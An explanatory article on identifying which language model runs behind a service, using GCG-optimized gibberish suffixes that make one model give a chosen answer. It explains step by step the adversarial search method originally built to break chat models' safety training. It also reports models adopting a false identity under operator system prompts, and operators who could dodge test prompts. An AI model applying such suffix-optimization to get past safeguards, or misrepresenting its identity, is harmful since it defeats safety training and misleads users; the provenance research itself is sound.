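# Optimized adversarial prompts that elicit a target answer from only one language model

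## Recognising a language model from its answers

A language model fingerprint is a pattern in a model's behaviour that distinguishes it from other models. One way to obtain a fingerprint is to use a computer search to find a prompt that makes one model give an answer chosen in advance that other models rarely give. The model's owner can then send that prompt to a chatbot or other service whose underlying model is unknown. If the service gives the chosen answer, that is evidence that it runs the owner's model or a modified copy of it.

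*TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a request for a random number between 0 and 1000, followed by a short string of gibberish. The owner's model replies 314, and other models reply with arbitrary numbers. *ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the gibberish before a question that any model can answer, such as where the sun rises. The owner's model answers "north". The *reference model* is the model whose owner builds the prompts, and the *suspect model* is the model behind the unknown service. The *target answer* is the answer fixed in advance, and an *optimized prompt* is the request or question together with the gibberish.

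### From question to answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The service picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer $x^1, \dots, x^n$ to a prompt $c$ is therefore a product:

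$$p(x^1,\dots,x^n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x^i \mid c, x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})$$

A target answer is likely only if each of its tokens is likely given the tokens before it. The answer also depends on how the service picks each token. With greedy decoding, the service always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same answer. If it instead samples tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same input can give different answers.

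The model receives more text than the user typed. In Jin and colleagues' example, the server inserts the question into a *prompt template*. The template begins with a sentence describing a chat between a curious human and a helpful assistant, followed by a label for the human's turn, the question, and a label after which the model writes its reply. Many services also add a *system prompt* with standing instructions from the operator, for example to act as a support agent for a games console. The tester controls only the question and does not see the rest of the input.

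Operators change the models too. *Fine-tuning* is further training on new examples, which alters the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. *Quantization* stores those weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. *Merging* combines the weights of several models. The result is a *derived model*. Derived models are common because training a model from scratch is expensive. According to Jin and colleagues, training the Llama 2 models, which Meta released in 2023, took 3.3 million GPU hours, worth more than $13 million at cloud prices. Fine-tuning can run on a consumer graphics card. Jin and colleagues also report that by May 2024 there were over 15,000 Llama-2-related models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

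The owner knows much more about the reference model than about the suspect model. The owner has full ("white-box") access to the reference model, including the weights, the token probabilities and the gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would shift the probability of the target answer. The owner usually gets only text from the suspect model ("black-box" access). *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds a "gray-box" level for services that also return token probabilities. Text alone is the hardest case. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites earlier comparisons in which black-box methods were clearly less reliable than methods that inspect the weights, and attributes the gap to the randomness of generated text.

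### Licences and leaks

An owner might want such a test in two situations. In the first, the owner has published the weights under a licence and suspects that somebody is breaking it. The usual example is Llama 2, which Gubri and colleagues describe as licensed for commercial use only by companies with fewer than 700 million monthly active users. The clause in Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* is narrower. It applies only to companies that were above the limit in the calendar month before the release date, which Fortune (2023) identified as June 2023. Those companies must request a licence from Meta, but a company that passed 700 million users later does not have to. Even a perfect test on a very large service would therefore show only that the service uses Llama 2. To establish a breach, the owner would also need the company's user count for that month, which a prompt can't reveal.

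Other licences set ongoing limits. In July 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI attached a clause to its Kimi K2 model requiring any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" on its interface (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The clause also covers derivative works, so enforcing it can depend on whether a product's model is derived from Kimi K2.

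That kind of question came up in March 2026, when the coding-tool company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without naming its base model. VentureBeat reported that a developer routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy and within hours found a model ID containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot confirmed that the use was commercially licensed. Nobody recognised the model from its answers. But Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again. After that, an outsider would have had little except the answers to go on. Composer 2 would also have been hard to identify that way, because so much of its training came after the Kimi base. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on a large, mostly code-based data mix, followed by reinforcement learning,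 and a Cursor executive estimated that only about a quarter of the total computing effort came from the Kimi base.

The other situation is a leak. On or about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. VentureBeat quoted Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, as saying that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old Mistral model, which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. In this case, Mistral recognised a file that anyone could download. If Miqu Dev had instead put the file behind a paid chat service, Mistral would have had to identify the model from its replies.

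### The same model, or a descendant of it

Gubri and colleagues aim to verify that the suspect model is exactly the reference model, which is an *identity test*. A new system prompt or different sampling settings should not affect the result, since those don't change the weights, but a fine-tuned copy counts as a non-match. Jin and colleagues also want to catch fine-tuned copies, so they use a *lineage test*, which checks whether the suspect is the reference model or a model derived from it.

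Enforcing a licence mostly requires a lineage test, because the terms cover derivative works. An identity test can be enough for a leaked file that is run unchanged. The Mistral leak falls between these cases, because the file was a quantized copy and so not quite the model Mistral had trained. Mistral had also started from Llama 2, so a lineage test run by Meta could also have been correctly positive without showing that anything had leaked.

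Published comparisons tend to blur the distinction between identifying an exact model and tracing lineage, which includes recognising modified copies. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) states that TRAP is for exact identity and that its prompts are not meant to carry over to modified copies, but then ranks it against lineage methods on a lineage task. The ranking uses AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true match scores above a randomly chosen non-match, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The paper's own method, TCF, averages 0.9861 over four model families, ZeroPrint (the method of *Reading Between the Lines*) 0.9128, ProFLingo 0.8880 and TRAP 0.7931.

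TRAP's last place is weak evidence of how well it recognises an exact copy, which is the task it was designed for. Even a test that flags the exact copy and nothing else would score poorly on a lineage task whose true matches are that copy and 19 fine-tuned ones. The exact copy would beat every non-match, but the other 19 would tie with the non-matches, and a tie counts as half. The AUC would be $\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{19}{20} = 0.525$, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The same caution applies to Hu and colleagues' use of TRAP as a baseline for LLMPrint, a lineage method they evaluate on 463 further-trained and 230 quantized models.

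### Found in the model, or trained into it

An owner can mark a model before releasing it. A common kind of mark is a *backdoor*, which is a form of model *watermark*. The owner fine-tunes the model to give a fixed reply to a secret trigger phrase, and later sends the phrase to a suspect service to check for that reply. Text watermarks instead skew a model's choice of words so that the owner can recognise text it produced. A fingerprint in the narrow sense is something distinctive that the owner finds in the unmodified model.

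Researchers use "fingerprinting" and "watermarking" inconsistently. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, call both fingerprinting and distinguish them as "intrinsic" and "invasive". *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) uses "black-box model fingerprinting" for a signature that the owner embeds before release, and also calls its method a watermark strategy. Jin and colleagues reclassify an earlier backdoor method as watermarking, although its developers had called it fingerprinting. Optimized prompts are fingerprints in the narrow, intrinsic sense.

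After a leak, an owner who had not already marked the model can use only the intrinsic kind. Retraining the owner's own copy does not change the leaked one. A search for optimized prompts needs only the original weights, which the owner still has, so it can start after the leak. Jin and colleagues cite the Mistral case to show that an owner may get no chance to add a watermark first. The example is odd, because Mensch said the leaked copy carried one. A company can mark copies before giving them to selected customers, but it may not have marked a file that an intruder takes from its servers.

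Jin and colleagues add a second advantage. Revealing a backdoor trigger to prove a claim enables the operator to train the backdoor away, whereas the owner of a fingerprint can publish the old prompts and generate new ones. However, embedding lets the owner design the signal and make it strong, while a fingerprint relies on quirks the model already has. *The Shape of Ownership*, which tests embedded signals, reports successful verification in all 57 combinations of marked model and test condition, with no false alarms among the unmarked models.

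### Why not just ask?

Gubri and colleagues first tried simple questions, asking several chat models what they were, who had designed them and whether they had any relation to a named company. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B-chat answered correctly. Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B answered that it was BlenderBot 3.0 from Facebook's AI research group and had no relation to Mistral. A version of Mixtral fine-tuned by Nous Research answered that it was OpenAI's InstructGPT, and OpenChat 3.5 answered that it was GPT-4. The wrong answers probably come from fine-tuning on other models' outputs, which can train a model to give another model's name as its own.

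The models that answered correctly were easy to disguise. With a system prompt that included the name Claude, the maker Anthropic and the instruction that it had never heard of OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo called itself Claude and explained what Anthropic was. GPT-3.5 Turbo also took on the false name, and Llama-2-70B-chat could pass as either ChatGPT or Claude. These are single conversations with models from 2023 and early 2024, so they give no error rate for current ones. Newer models probably have the same weakness, though, because a model that follows its operator's instructions more closely should, if anything, be better at keeping up a false name.

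A subtler idea is to ask for something arbitrary and look for habits. Gubri and colleagues collected 10,000 replies to a request for a random string of four digits. Some models did have strong habits, but several shared the same one: Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B answered "1234" every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave it in 1.3% of replies. Llama-2-13B-chat had a number of its own, 4529, and never deviated from it as long as it ran under its default system prompt. Under other system prompts, none of them written with this question in mind, the favourite changed:

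| System prompt | Llama-2-13B-chat's "random" number |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 default | 4529 |
| OpenAI default, FastChat default, Xbox support agent | 4289 |
| Marketing writer | 8273 |
| JSON formatter | 4567 |
| Shakespearean writer | 2341 |

An owner who had recorded 4529 as the model's signature would have failed to recognise the model behind any of these services. TRAP also asks for random digits, but it adds a string, found by search, that makes the model answer with a number the owner chose.

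The last simple method they tried uses *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is to a given model. A model's own writing tends to have lower perplexity under that model than other writing does, so the owner can collect text from the suspect service and compute its perplexity under the reference model. The tests confirmed this tendency, but the scores of different models overlapped considerably, most of all for Llama-2-7B-chat. The best source of text also varied by model. Biomedical questions worked best for identifying Llama-2-7B-chat and worst for Guanaco-7B.

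Ordinary factual questions are no better for telling models apart because, as Wu and colleagues explain, unrelated models learn from much the same public knowledge and give the same correct answers. ProFLingo therefore uses prompts optimized to elicit a false answer, such as that the sun rises in the north.

### What a usable prompt has to do

These failures point to two requirements. The first is specificity, which means that models unrelated to the reference model must not give the target answer, as they did with "1234". If they do, the test produces a false positive, which can lead to accusing an innocent company. The second is that the answer must survive changes, which Llama-2-13B-chat's 4529 did not. An identity test must tolerate changes to system prompts, templates and sampling, and a lineage test must also tolerate changes to the weights. If the answer doesn't survive, the test produces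 a false negative. Hu and colleagues call these two properties uniqueness and robustness. They can conflict, because a prompt that exploits very fine details of one model may stop working once fine-tuning disturbs those details.

Xu and colleagues list five criteria for fingerprints in general. Optimized prompts automatically meet the harmlessness criterion, since they leave the model unchanged, but not the stealthiness criterion. An operator who can pick out the test prompts can refuse them or answer them with a different model, so the prompts should be inconspicuous, and a run of gibberish beside a question about the sunrise is conspicuous. Wu and colleagues assume that the operator has not seen the prompts in advance and that the service answers them like any others. Gubri and colleagues concede that a filter on the perplexity of incoming text could defend against their prompts.

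## Searching for the prompt with greedy coordinate gradient

TRAP, ProFLingo, LLMPrint and TCF find their strings in much the same way. The owner starts from an arbitrary string of tokens and keeps swapping tokens to make the target answer more probable. TRAP, LLMPrint and TCF use a search algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), and ProFLingo uses a close variant. Gubri and colleagues took GCG from a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, who devised it to break the safety training of chat models.

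### The loss

The search needs a single number to push down. That number is the *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the target answer. For a target made of tokens $t^1, \dots, t^m$ and a prompt $c$,

$$L(c) = -\log p(t^1,\dots,t^m \mid c) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(t^i \mid c, t^1,\dots,t^{i-1})$$

A loss of 0 means the model is certain to give the target answer, and a loss of 2.3 means it does so about one time in ten. The loss is a sum over the answer's tokens, so a single very improbable token is enough to keep it high.

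TRAP's target is a stock opening, in which the model agrees to supply a random string of a given number of digits, followed by the chosen number. A chat model writes such an opening readily, so most of the optimization presumably goes toward eliciting the right digits. ProFLingo adds up the losses under two prompt templates. TCF's target answer is only a single letter.

GCG reaches short targets much more easily than long ones. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used it to make chat models reproduce given sentences word for word. For targets of up to 10 tokens, they succeeded 91% of the time with Vicuna-7B and 71% with the 7B Llama 2 model. For targets longer than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% and 10%, respectively. They suggest that the gibberish mostly influences the first few tokens of the answer, after which the model relies more on what it has just written. The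 effect was milder in TRAP, where the average final loss on Llama-2-7B-chat was 0.069 for four-digit numbers and 0.140 for five-digit ones.

### Why the search can't simply follow the gradient

Developers train language models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This works because a weight can take any value, but a prompt's tokens can't be adjusted slightly because there are no intermediate values between one token, such as "lamp", and another.

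We can still compute a gradient. The model represents each position in the prompt as a *one-hot vector*, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token at that position is 1 and all the others are 0. If we treat the entries as if they could take fractional values, we can calculate how a small change in each would affect the loss. But a step of gradient descent would then produce a mixture, such as 0.7 of one token, 0.2 of another and tiny amounts of thousands more, which can't be entered as text. Rounding the mixture to the nearest real token gives a different input, which may not reduce the loss.

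Trying every possible prompt is also infeasible. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are roughly $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens. About 640,000 strings differ from the current one in a single position, and checking each requires running the model. GCG uses the gradient only to choose a few hundred of these single-token swaps to check.

### One step of GCG

The string has a fixed length, and each step changes one token in it:

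1. **Compute the gradient.** The owner runs the reference model on the current prompt and target, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at every position of the string. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at position $i$ should change the loss by roughly $$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{i,a}}$$ where $e_{i,b}$ is the entry for token $b$ in the vector at position $i$. A single gradient computation gives this estimate for all 640,000 swaps.
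2. **Make a shortlist.** At each position, the search keeps the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradient, which are the ones that should lower the loss most.
3. **Test a sample.** It picks $B$ swaps at random from the combined shortlist, makes each one in a separate copy of the string, and runs the model to get the true loss of each copy.
4. **Keep the best.** The copy with the lowest true loss becomes the current string, and the next step starts from there.

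The third stage is necessary because, as *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) explains, the gradient gives only a linear approximation of a swap's effect. GCG extends an older algorithm, AutoPrompt, which picks one position in advance and looks for a replacement there. GCG instead considers all positions at every step, and the paper reports that this small difference substantially improves results at the same computational complexity.

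The best copy in the sample may still be worse than the string it replaces, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. Gubri and colleagues therefore keep the string with the lowest loss from the whole run, not the last one.

### A worked example

Suppose that the target answer is "52", the string has three positions, and the vocabulary has five tokens. In this made-up model each token has a value: tile −1, fern 0, lamp 1, moss 2 and rope 3. The model multiplies the values by 1, ½ and 2 at the first, second and third positions, and adds up the results to get a score $u$. The loss for "52" is

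$$L = 0.1 + 0.2\,(u-3)^2$$

so the target answer is most probable when the score is exactly 3.

The search starts from "fern fern fern". The score is 0 and the loss is 1.9, which corresponds to a 15% chance of "52". The slope of the loss at this point is −1.2, so the gradient predicts that every extra point of score will lower the loss by 1.2. With $k = 2$, the shortlist at every position consists of rope and moss. Four of the six shortlisted swaps go into the random sample:

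| Swap | New score | Predicted change in loss | True loss | Chance of "52" | In the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 3 to rope | 6 | −7.2 | 1.9 | 15% | yes |
| Position 3 to moss | 4 | −4.8 | 0.3 | 74% | yes |
| Position 1 to rope | 3 | −3.6 | 0.1 | 90% | yes |
| Position 1 to moss | 2 | −2.4 | 0.3 | 74% | no |
| Position 2 to rope | 1.5 | −1.8 | 0.55 | 58% | no |
| Position 2 to moss | 1 | −1.2 | 0.9 | 41% | yes |

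The swap ranked first by gradient, rope at position 3, leaves the loss at 1.9 because it overshoots the ideal score by as much as the original string fell short. The predicted fall of 7.2 was impossible, since it would have made the loss negative. The best swap ranks only third by gradient. The search finds it by measuring the true losses, and the new string is "rope fern fern".

If the sample had missed that swap, the search would have put moss at position 3 and reached a loss of 0.3. The gradient computed at the next step would then favour a lower score, and changing position 1 to tile would bring the score to 3. A poor sample usually slows the search a little, but it doesn't necessarily make the result worse.

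### Choosing the settings

The methods differ in how long a string they use, how widely they look at each step and how long they keep going:

| | TRAP | ProFLingo | LLMPrint | TCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of string (tokens) | 20 | 32 | 20 | 20 |
| Shortlist per position ($k$) | 256 | 128 | GCG default | 64 |
| Swaps tried per step | 512 | 16 at each position, 512 in all | GCG default | 128 |
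| Steps | 1,500 | 256 | 1,000 | up to 200 |
| Swaps kept per step | 1 | several | 1 | 1 |

A longer string gives the search more tokens to optimize. When Cherepanova and Zou lengthened their strings from 20 to 30 tokens, the success rate on a Llama 2 model rose from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for news headlines. But a longer run of gibberish is easier for an operator to notice. A very long string may also make a worse fingerprint. When Wu and colleagues varied the length for TCF, overly long or overly short strings could weaken the separation between derived and unrelated models.

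A larger $k$ lengthens the shortlist, which leaves room for good swaps whose benefit the gradient underestimates, like the winning one in the example, but also lets in more bad ones. TRAP's shortlist contains 5,120 swaps at each step, and the search tries a tenth of them. ProFLingo's contains 4,096, and the search tries an eighth of them, the same number at each position. Trying more swaps makes the sample more likely to include a very good one, but each trial requires another run of the model, and these runs take up most of the time.

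The ProFLingo variant can also use one gradient for several swaps. After making the best swap, it drops the other candidates for that position and, with the swap in place, looks for the best one among the remaining positions. It repeats this until a swap raises the loss, then undoes that swap. One round (an "epoch" in the paper) can therefore change many of the 32 tokens, so 256 rounds can include many more than 256 swaps. Unlike plain GCG, this procedure never accepts a worse string. This avoids wasted steps but could leave the search stuck in a local minimum that plain GCG would escape.

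It is less clear how many steps to run. Gubri and colleagues found that the loss drops sharply at first and then declines slowly. They ran 1,500 steps, where Zou and colleagues had used 500, because longer runs gave more reliable strings. The loss reached its lowest point on average between steps 1,172 and 1,261, depending on the model and the number of digits, so the later steps still helped. For LLMPrint, Hu and colleagues found that the gains ended sooner. With Llama-3-8B as the reference model, they detected 91.1% of derived models with 200 steps and 94.4% with 500, and 1,500 steps brought no further gain. However, LLMPrint's task is easier, because the model only has to prefer one word to another at the start of its answer.

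Gubri and colleagues expect another benefit from long runs, which is that extra steps will overfit the string to the reference model and so reduce its effect on other models. This would help an identity test but hurt a lineage test. However, they give overfitting as only one of several reasons why their strings are specific to the reference model, and they did not test the number of steps on its own.

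Wu and colleagues report nearly the opposite. In their tests, the prompts that pushed the reference model hardest towards the target answer could also push unrelated models towards it, so TCF stops searching as soon as the target answer is probable enough. Each finding may be right for its own kind of target. TCF's answers are the letters A to D, and an unrelated model is much easier to push towards one of four letters than towards a particular four-digit number.

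### From tokens to text and back

The search optimizes a sequence of tokens, but the owner has to send the prompt as text, and the service's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split that text differently. For example, if the search chose the token "sun" followed by the token "rise", the text would read "sunrise", which the tokenizer may well turn into a single token. The model would then receive a different sequence of tokens from the one the search optimized.

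Small differences of this kind can matter a great deal. When Cherepanova and Zou removed a single token from their optimized prompts, fewer than 20% still worked, and when they removed the punctuation, fewer than 3% did. Their targets were whole sentences. Prompts with one-word targets may be more robust, but it would be unwise to assume so.

Jin and colleagues therefore add a condition to the search. A string $x$ is acceptable only if turning it into text and back gives the same tokens:

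$$x = \text{encode}(\text{decode}(x))$$

They discard every candidate swap that fails this check before measuring its loss. The check is especially important for ProFLingo, because it builds its strings from word fragments with no spaces between them, and neighbouring fragments can easily merge. The check covers the complete prompt as well as the string, so it also catches a final fragment that would merge with the words after it.

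Passing the check guarantees the right tokens only if the suspect model uses the same tokenizer as the reference model. Ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copies keep that tokenizer, but if a developer has added tokens to the vocabulary, for instance to handle another language better, the copy may split the same text differently.

The tokenizer also limits which models an owner can combine in one search. It is sometimes useful to optimize a string on several models at once by adding up their losses and gradients. RoFL, a lineage method, does this with the reference model and some models derived from it. According to *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), RoFL starts from a random string of tokens and runs GCG until all of those models give the target answer.

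Adding gradients from different models makes sense only if their entries match. Entry 4,000 of the gradient at position 7 has to refer to the same token in every model, and position 7 has to be the same place in the string. Neither is true when the models use different tokenizers. Their losses can still be combined, because each loss can be computed on the same text with that model's own tokenizer, but without a common gradient there is no common shortlist of candidate tokens. Models derived from one reference model usually share its tokenizer, so this restriction is seldom a problem for a lineage test. It would make it much harder to search for a string that works on the reference model and fails on a range of unrelated ones.

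Optimizing a string for two models at once makes it less effective on each, even when the models share a tokenizer. When Gubri and colleagues optimized strings jointly on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, the models gave the four-digit target in 84.8% and 81.8% of replies, compared with 97% and 100% for strings optimized on each model separately.

### What a prompt costs

Jin et al. and Hu et al. each timed their own method. In 2026, Wu et al. reran TRAP and ProFLingo on a much smaller model to compare them with TCF, but did not name the hardware. The last column is the time per prompt multiplied by the number of prompts in the set.

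| Method | Reference model | Hardware | Time per prompt | Time for a full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFLingo | Llama-2-7B | one Nvidia A10G | about 1.5 hours | 75 hours (50 prompts) |
| Plain GCG, tested alongside ProFLingo | Llama-2-7B | one Nvidia A10G | about 2.5 hours | 125 hours (50 prompts) |
| LLMPrint | Llama-3-8B | one Nvidia RTX 6000 | about 0.2 hours | 60 hours (300 prompts) |
| LLMPrint | GPT-OSS-20B | one Nvidia H200 | about 0.1 hours | 30 hours (300 prompts) |
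| TRAP, 2026 rerun | Qwen3-1.7B Base | not named | 7,836 seconds (2.2 hours) | 44 hours (20 prompts) |
| ProFLingo, 2026 rerun | Qwen3-1.7B Base | not named | 1,550 seconds (26 minutes) | 22 hours (50 prompts) |
| TCF | Qwen3-1.7B Base | not named | 1,201 seconds (20 minutes) | 7 hours (20 prompts) |

Gubri and colleagues ran TRAP on Tesla V100 cards with 32 GB of memory but did not report the time per prompt, so this report's only timing for TRAP comes from the 2026 rerun.

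These figures are a poor guide to which method is inherently faster. LLMPrint completed 1,000 GCG steps in about 12 minutes, whereas Jin and colleagues' plain GCG run took 2.5 hours for 256. Each LLMPrint step was therefore roughly 50 times faster, although both runs used 24 GB cards and models of similar size. Jin and colleagues scored every swap under two templates, which explains a factor of about two. LLMPrint's loss also depends only on the first token of the answer. The rest of the difference may come from trying fewer swaps per step, but Hu and colleagues say only that they used GCG's default settings.

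The 2026 comparison uses the same model throughout, but it still mostly compares settings. TRAP tried 768,000 swaps per prompt, 30 times TCF's maximum of 25,600, but took only 6.5 times as long, probably because TCF has to process a whole multiple-choice question with each swap. The ProFLingo rerun tried 8 swaps at each position, half as many as Jin and colleagues had used, so it would have taken longer at the original setting.

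All of these searches take little computation compared with training the model. Each prompt's search is independent, so an owner with 50 graphics cards could make all 50 ProFLingo prompts in an afternoon and then use them on any number of suspect services. But the largest model in the table has only 20 billion parameters. A much larger model would need more hardware to hold it and more computation for every swap, because each trial runs the full model.

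## Identifying one exact model with TRAP

TRAP (Targeted Random Adversarial Prompt) tests a model's identity by applying this search to a request for random digits, which has no correct answer. The optimized string is called the *suffix* because it follows the request.

### The procedure

For a target of $N$ digits, Gubri and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw $N$ digits at random. The target is a string, so it can begin with a zero. Their published examples include 037 and 0414.
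2. Write the request, "Write a random string composed of [N] digits", tell the model to reply with nothing else, and append 20 arbitrary tokens.
3. Run GCG for 1,500 steps to make the reference model answer "Sure, here is a random string of [N] digits:" followed by the target. The search skips any swap that would bring in a number-related token.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss from the whole run. The search continues even after a suffix starts to work.
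5. Send the finished prompt to the suspect model and look for an unbroken run of digits in the reply. If the run equals the target, the reply is a hit. A single wrong digit makes it a miss, and a reply with no run of $N$ digits is invalid.

The request is for the digits alone, but the search optimizes for an answer with a polite opening. This mismatch is harmless because only the digits are scored.

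For a model with public weights, an outside investigator could build the prompts as well as the owner. Parameter Lab, the company that developed TRAP, also includes the suffixes from the experiments on its code page, *TRAP Source Code*. An owner investigating a real case would keep the suffixes private until after the test.

### Why ask for a random number

Unlike a factual question, a request for $N$ random digits has $10^N$ acceptable answers. A model unaffected by the suffix should not favor the target. If all answers are equally likely, the chance of an accidental match is $10^{-N}$, or one in 10,000 for four digits. The reference model should give the target nearly every time, so one short reply can be strong evidence of a model's identity. A program can score the reply by comparing two strings.

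In practice, chat models give some answers far more often than others. Several older models always answered "1234" when there was no suffix, and newer models also favour particular numbers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of replies. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of replies. Models from five other families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

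The training that turns a language model into a chat assistant makes the problem worse. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probability of each integer from the models' token probabilities instead of counting replies. In all 15 pairs, the distribution was less even in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model it came from. In the most extreme case, Ansari asked a small Gemma model from Google for a number from 1 to 30 and started its reply with "Answer:". The model put practically all of its probability on 17.

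Drawing the target at random solves part of this problem. Suppose an unrelated model gives each string $t$ with probability $q(t)$, however uneven. If the owner draws targets evenly from all $10^N$ strings, the average chance of a match is

$$\sum_t 10^{-N}\, q(t) = 10^{-N} \sum_t q(t) = 10^{-N}$$

or slightly less if some replies are invalid. The average is therefore the same as for a perfectly random model, but the risk is concentrated in a few targets. A model that always answers "1234" can never match 9,999 of the four-digit targets, and it matches the remaining one every time. An owner who happened to draw 1234 would get a false match, and repeating the prompt would only confirm it.

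Using several different targets is therefore safer than sending one prompt many times. The owner can also discard known favourites such as 1234, but a list of favourites is never complete, because they vary by model. Coronado-Blázquez (2025) found in *Deterministic or probabilistic?* that they also vary with the language of the prompt. Ansari found that tuned models almost never give the ends of the range or multiples of ten, so 5000 might be a safer target than most. However, Ansari's ranges stopped at 100, and models may treat strings of digits differently.

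*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that sufficiently powerful models can now produce fairly good random numbers by running code or by working through the steps of a random number generator. This brings unrelated models closer to the $10^{-N}$ ideal, unless the code they write contains a fixed seed, a starting value that makes the generator produce the same numbers on every run. Running code could also cause false negatives. If a service lets the reference model run code to answer the request, the digits may come from the code, and the suffix may have no effect on them.

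### Keeping the answer out of the suffix

The calculation above also assumes that the suffix gives other models no information about the target. Plain GCG does not ensure this because its loss depends only on the reference model, so a suffix that works on any model scores as well as one that works only on the reference model. The easiest way to make a model write 314 is to put 314 in the prompt. When Gubri and colleagues ran plain GCG, it produced suffixes that contained the target as digits, English words such as "thirty-one", Roman numerals or foreign words such as the French "quatorze".

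Excluding digits is not enough to keep the target number out of the suffix. One search excluded only digits, with 4713 as the target and Llama-2-7B-chat as the reference model. The resulting suffix included "forty sevenones Those XIII digits consisting", which contains 47 in words and 13 in Roman numerals. Guanaco-13B, a model the search had not used, consistently answered 4713.

TRAP therefore excludes tokens that can express a number. Gubri and colleagues compiled 445 such words, including digits, ordinals, prefixes such as "tri", shapes such as "hexagon", and even "octopus". The list also covers number words, months and days of the week in English, French, Spanish, Italian, German and Portuguese. They added Roman numerals and the names of centuries. With the Llama 2 tokenizer, this excluded 432 tokens. The search also considers only ASCII tokens, which rules out accented letters and other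 scripts.

They translated the words with Google Translate and corrected the results by hand. They caught "Puede", which is Spanish for the verb "may" rather than the month, but the published list still translates the month March as "Marsch" in German and "Marchar" in Portuguese, which both refer to marching. These mistakes probably made little difference, since the correct words, "März" and "Março", contain non-ASCII characters.

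A more serious weakness is that the filter works on single tokens, while the search can build a word from several. It also covers only six languages. Gubri and colleagues published 30 sample suffixes for Llama-2-7B-chat, and several contain what look like hints:

| Target | Text in the suffix | Possible hint |
|---|---|---|
| 9275 | "nineth" | nine |
| 8152 | "eighht" | eight |
| 6185 | "sechs" | six, in German |
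| 627 | "czerwca" | June, the sixth month, in Polish |
| 441 | "kwietnia" | April, the fourth month, in Polish |

Each of these would reveal only the first digit. If another model always gave the hinted first digit and chose the remaining digits evenly, its chance of matching a four-digit target would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Some of the resemblances may be coincidences, and the full filter produced fewer false positives than plain GCG for all three reference models. Even so, an owner would benefit from reading the finished suffixes and discarding any that contain a recognisable number in any language.

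### How often the reference model gives its number

The main experiment used three reference models with 7 billion parameters each: Llama-2-7B-chat, Guanaco-7B and Vicuna-7B. For every model and target length, Gubri and colleagues optimized 100 suffixes and collected ten replies to each. The table gives the true positive rate, which is the share of valid replies that contained the target:

| | 3 digits | 4 digits | 5 digits |
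|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 99.3% | 95.2% | 76.8% |
| Guanaco-7B | 100% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96.0% | 97.0% | 75.5% |
| Accidental match, if all answers are equally likely | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

Leaving out invalid replies raises the rates only slightly. With five digits, Llama-2-7B-chat gave the target in 751 of 978 valid replies, and counting the 22 invalid replies as misses would lower the rate from 76.8% to 75.1%. The sample size matters more, because ten replies to the same prompt are likely to resemble one another, and 1,000 replies to 100 prompts may therefore be no more informative than 100 independent replies. In that case, the margin of error on the 95.2% figure would be about 4 percentage points, instead of 1.3 for 1,000 independent replies.

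Gubri and colleagues attribute the lower rates at five digits to the model having to reproduce more digits, but the drop is much too large to come from small errors accumulating. A rate of 99.3% for three digits corresponds to about 99.8% per digit, which would give 98.8% for five, whereas the observed rate was 76.8%. More likely, the search often fails to find a good 20-token suffix for a five-digit target. A longer suffix might help, though they did not try one.

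The owner can also test every finished suffix on the reference model and drop the unreliable ones, which takes far less time than the search. The published rates cover all 100 suffixes, so a selected set should do better, at least under the settings the owner tested.

Selecting by hit rate is safer than selecting by loss. For four-digit targets, the average loss was 0.155 on Guanaco-7B, more than twice the 0.069 on Llama-2-7B-chat, yet Guanaco-7B produced the target every time. One probable reason is that the loss also depends on the exact wording of the answer's opening. A model that outputs "Here's your string" and then the right digits scores a hit, even though its wording differs from the optimized answer.

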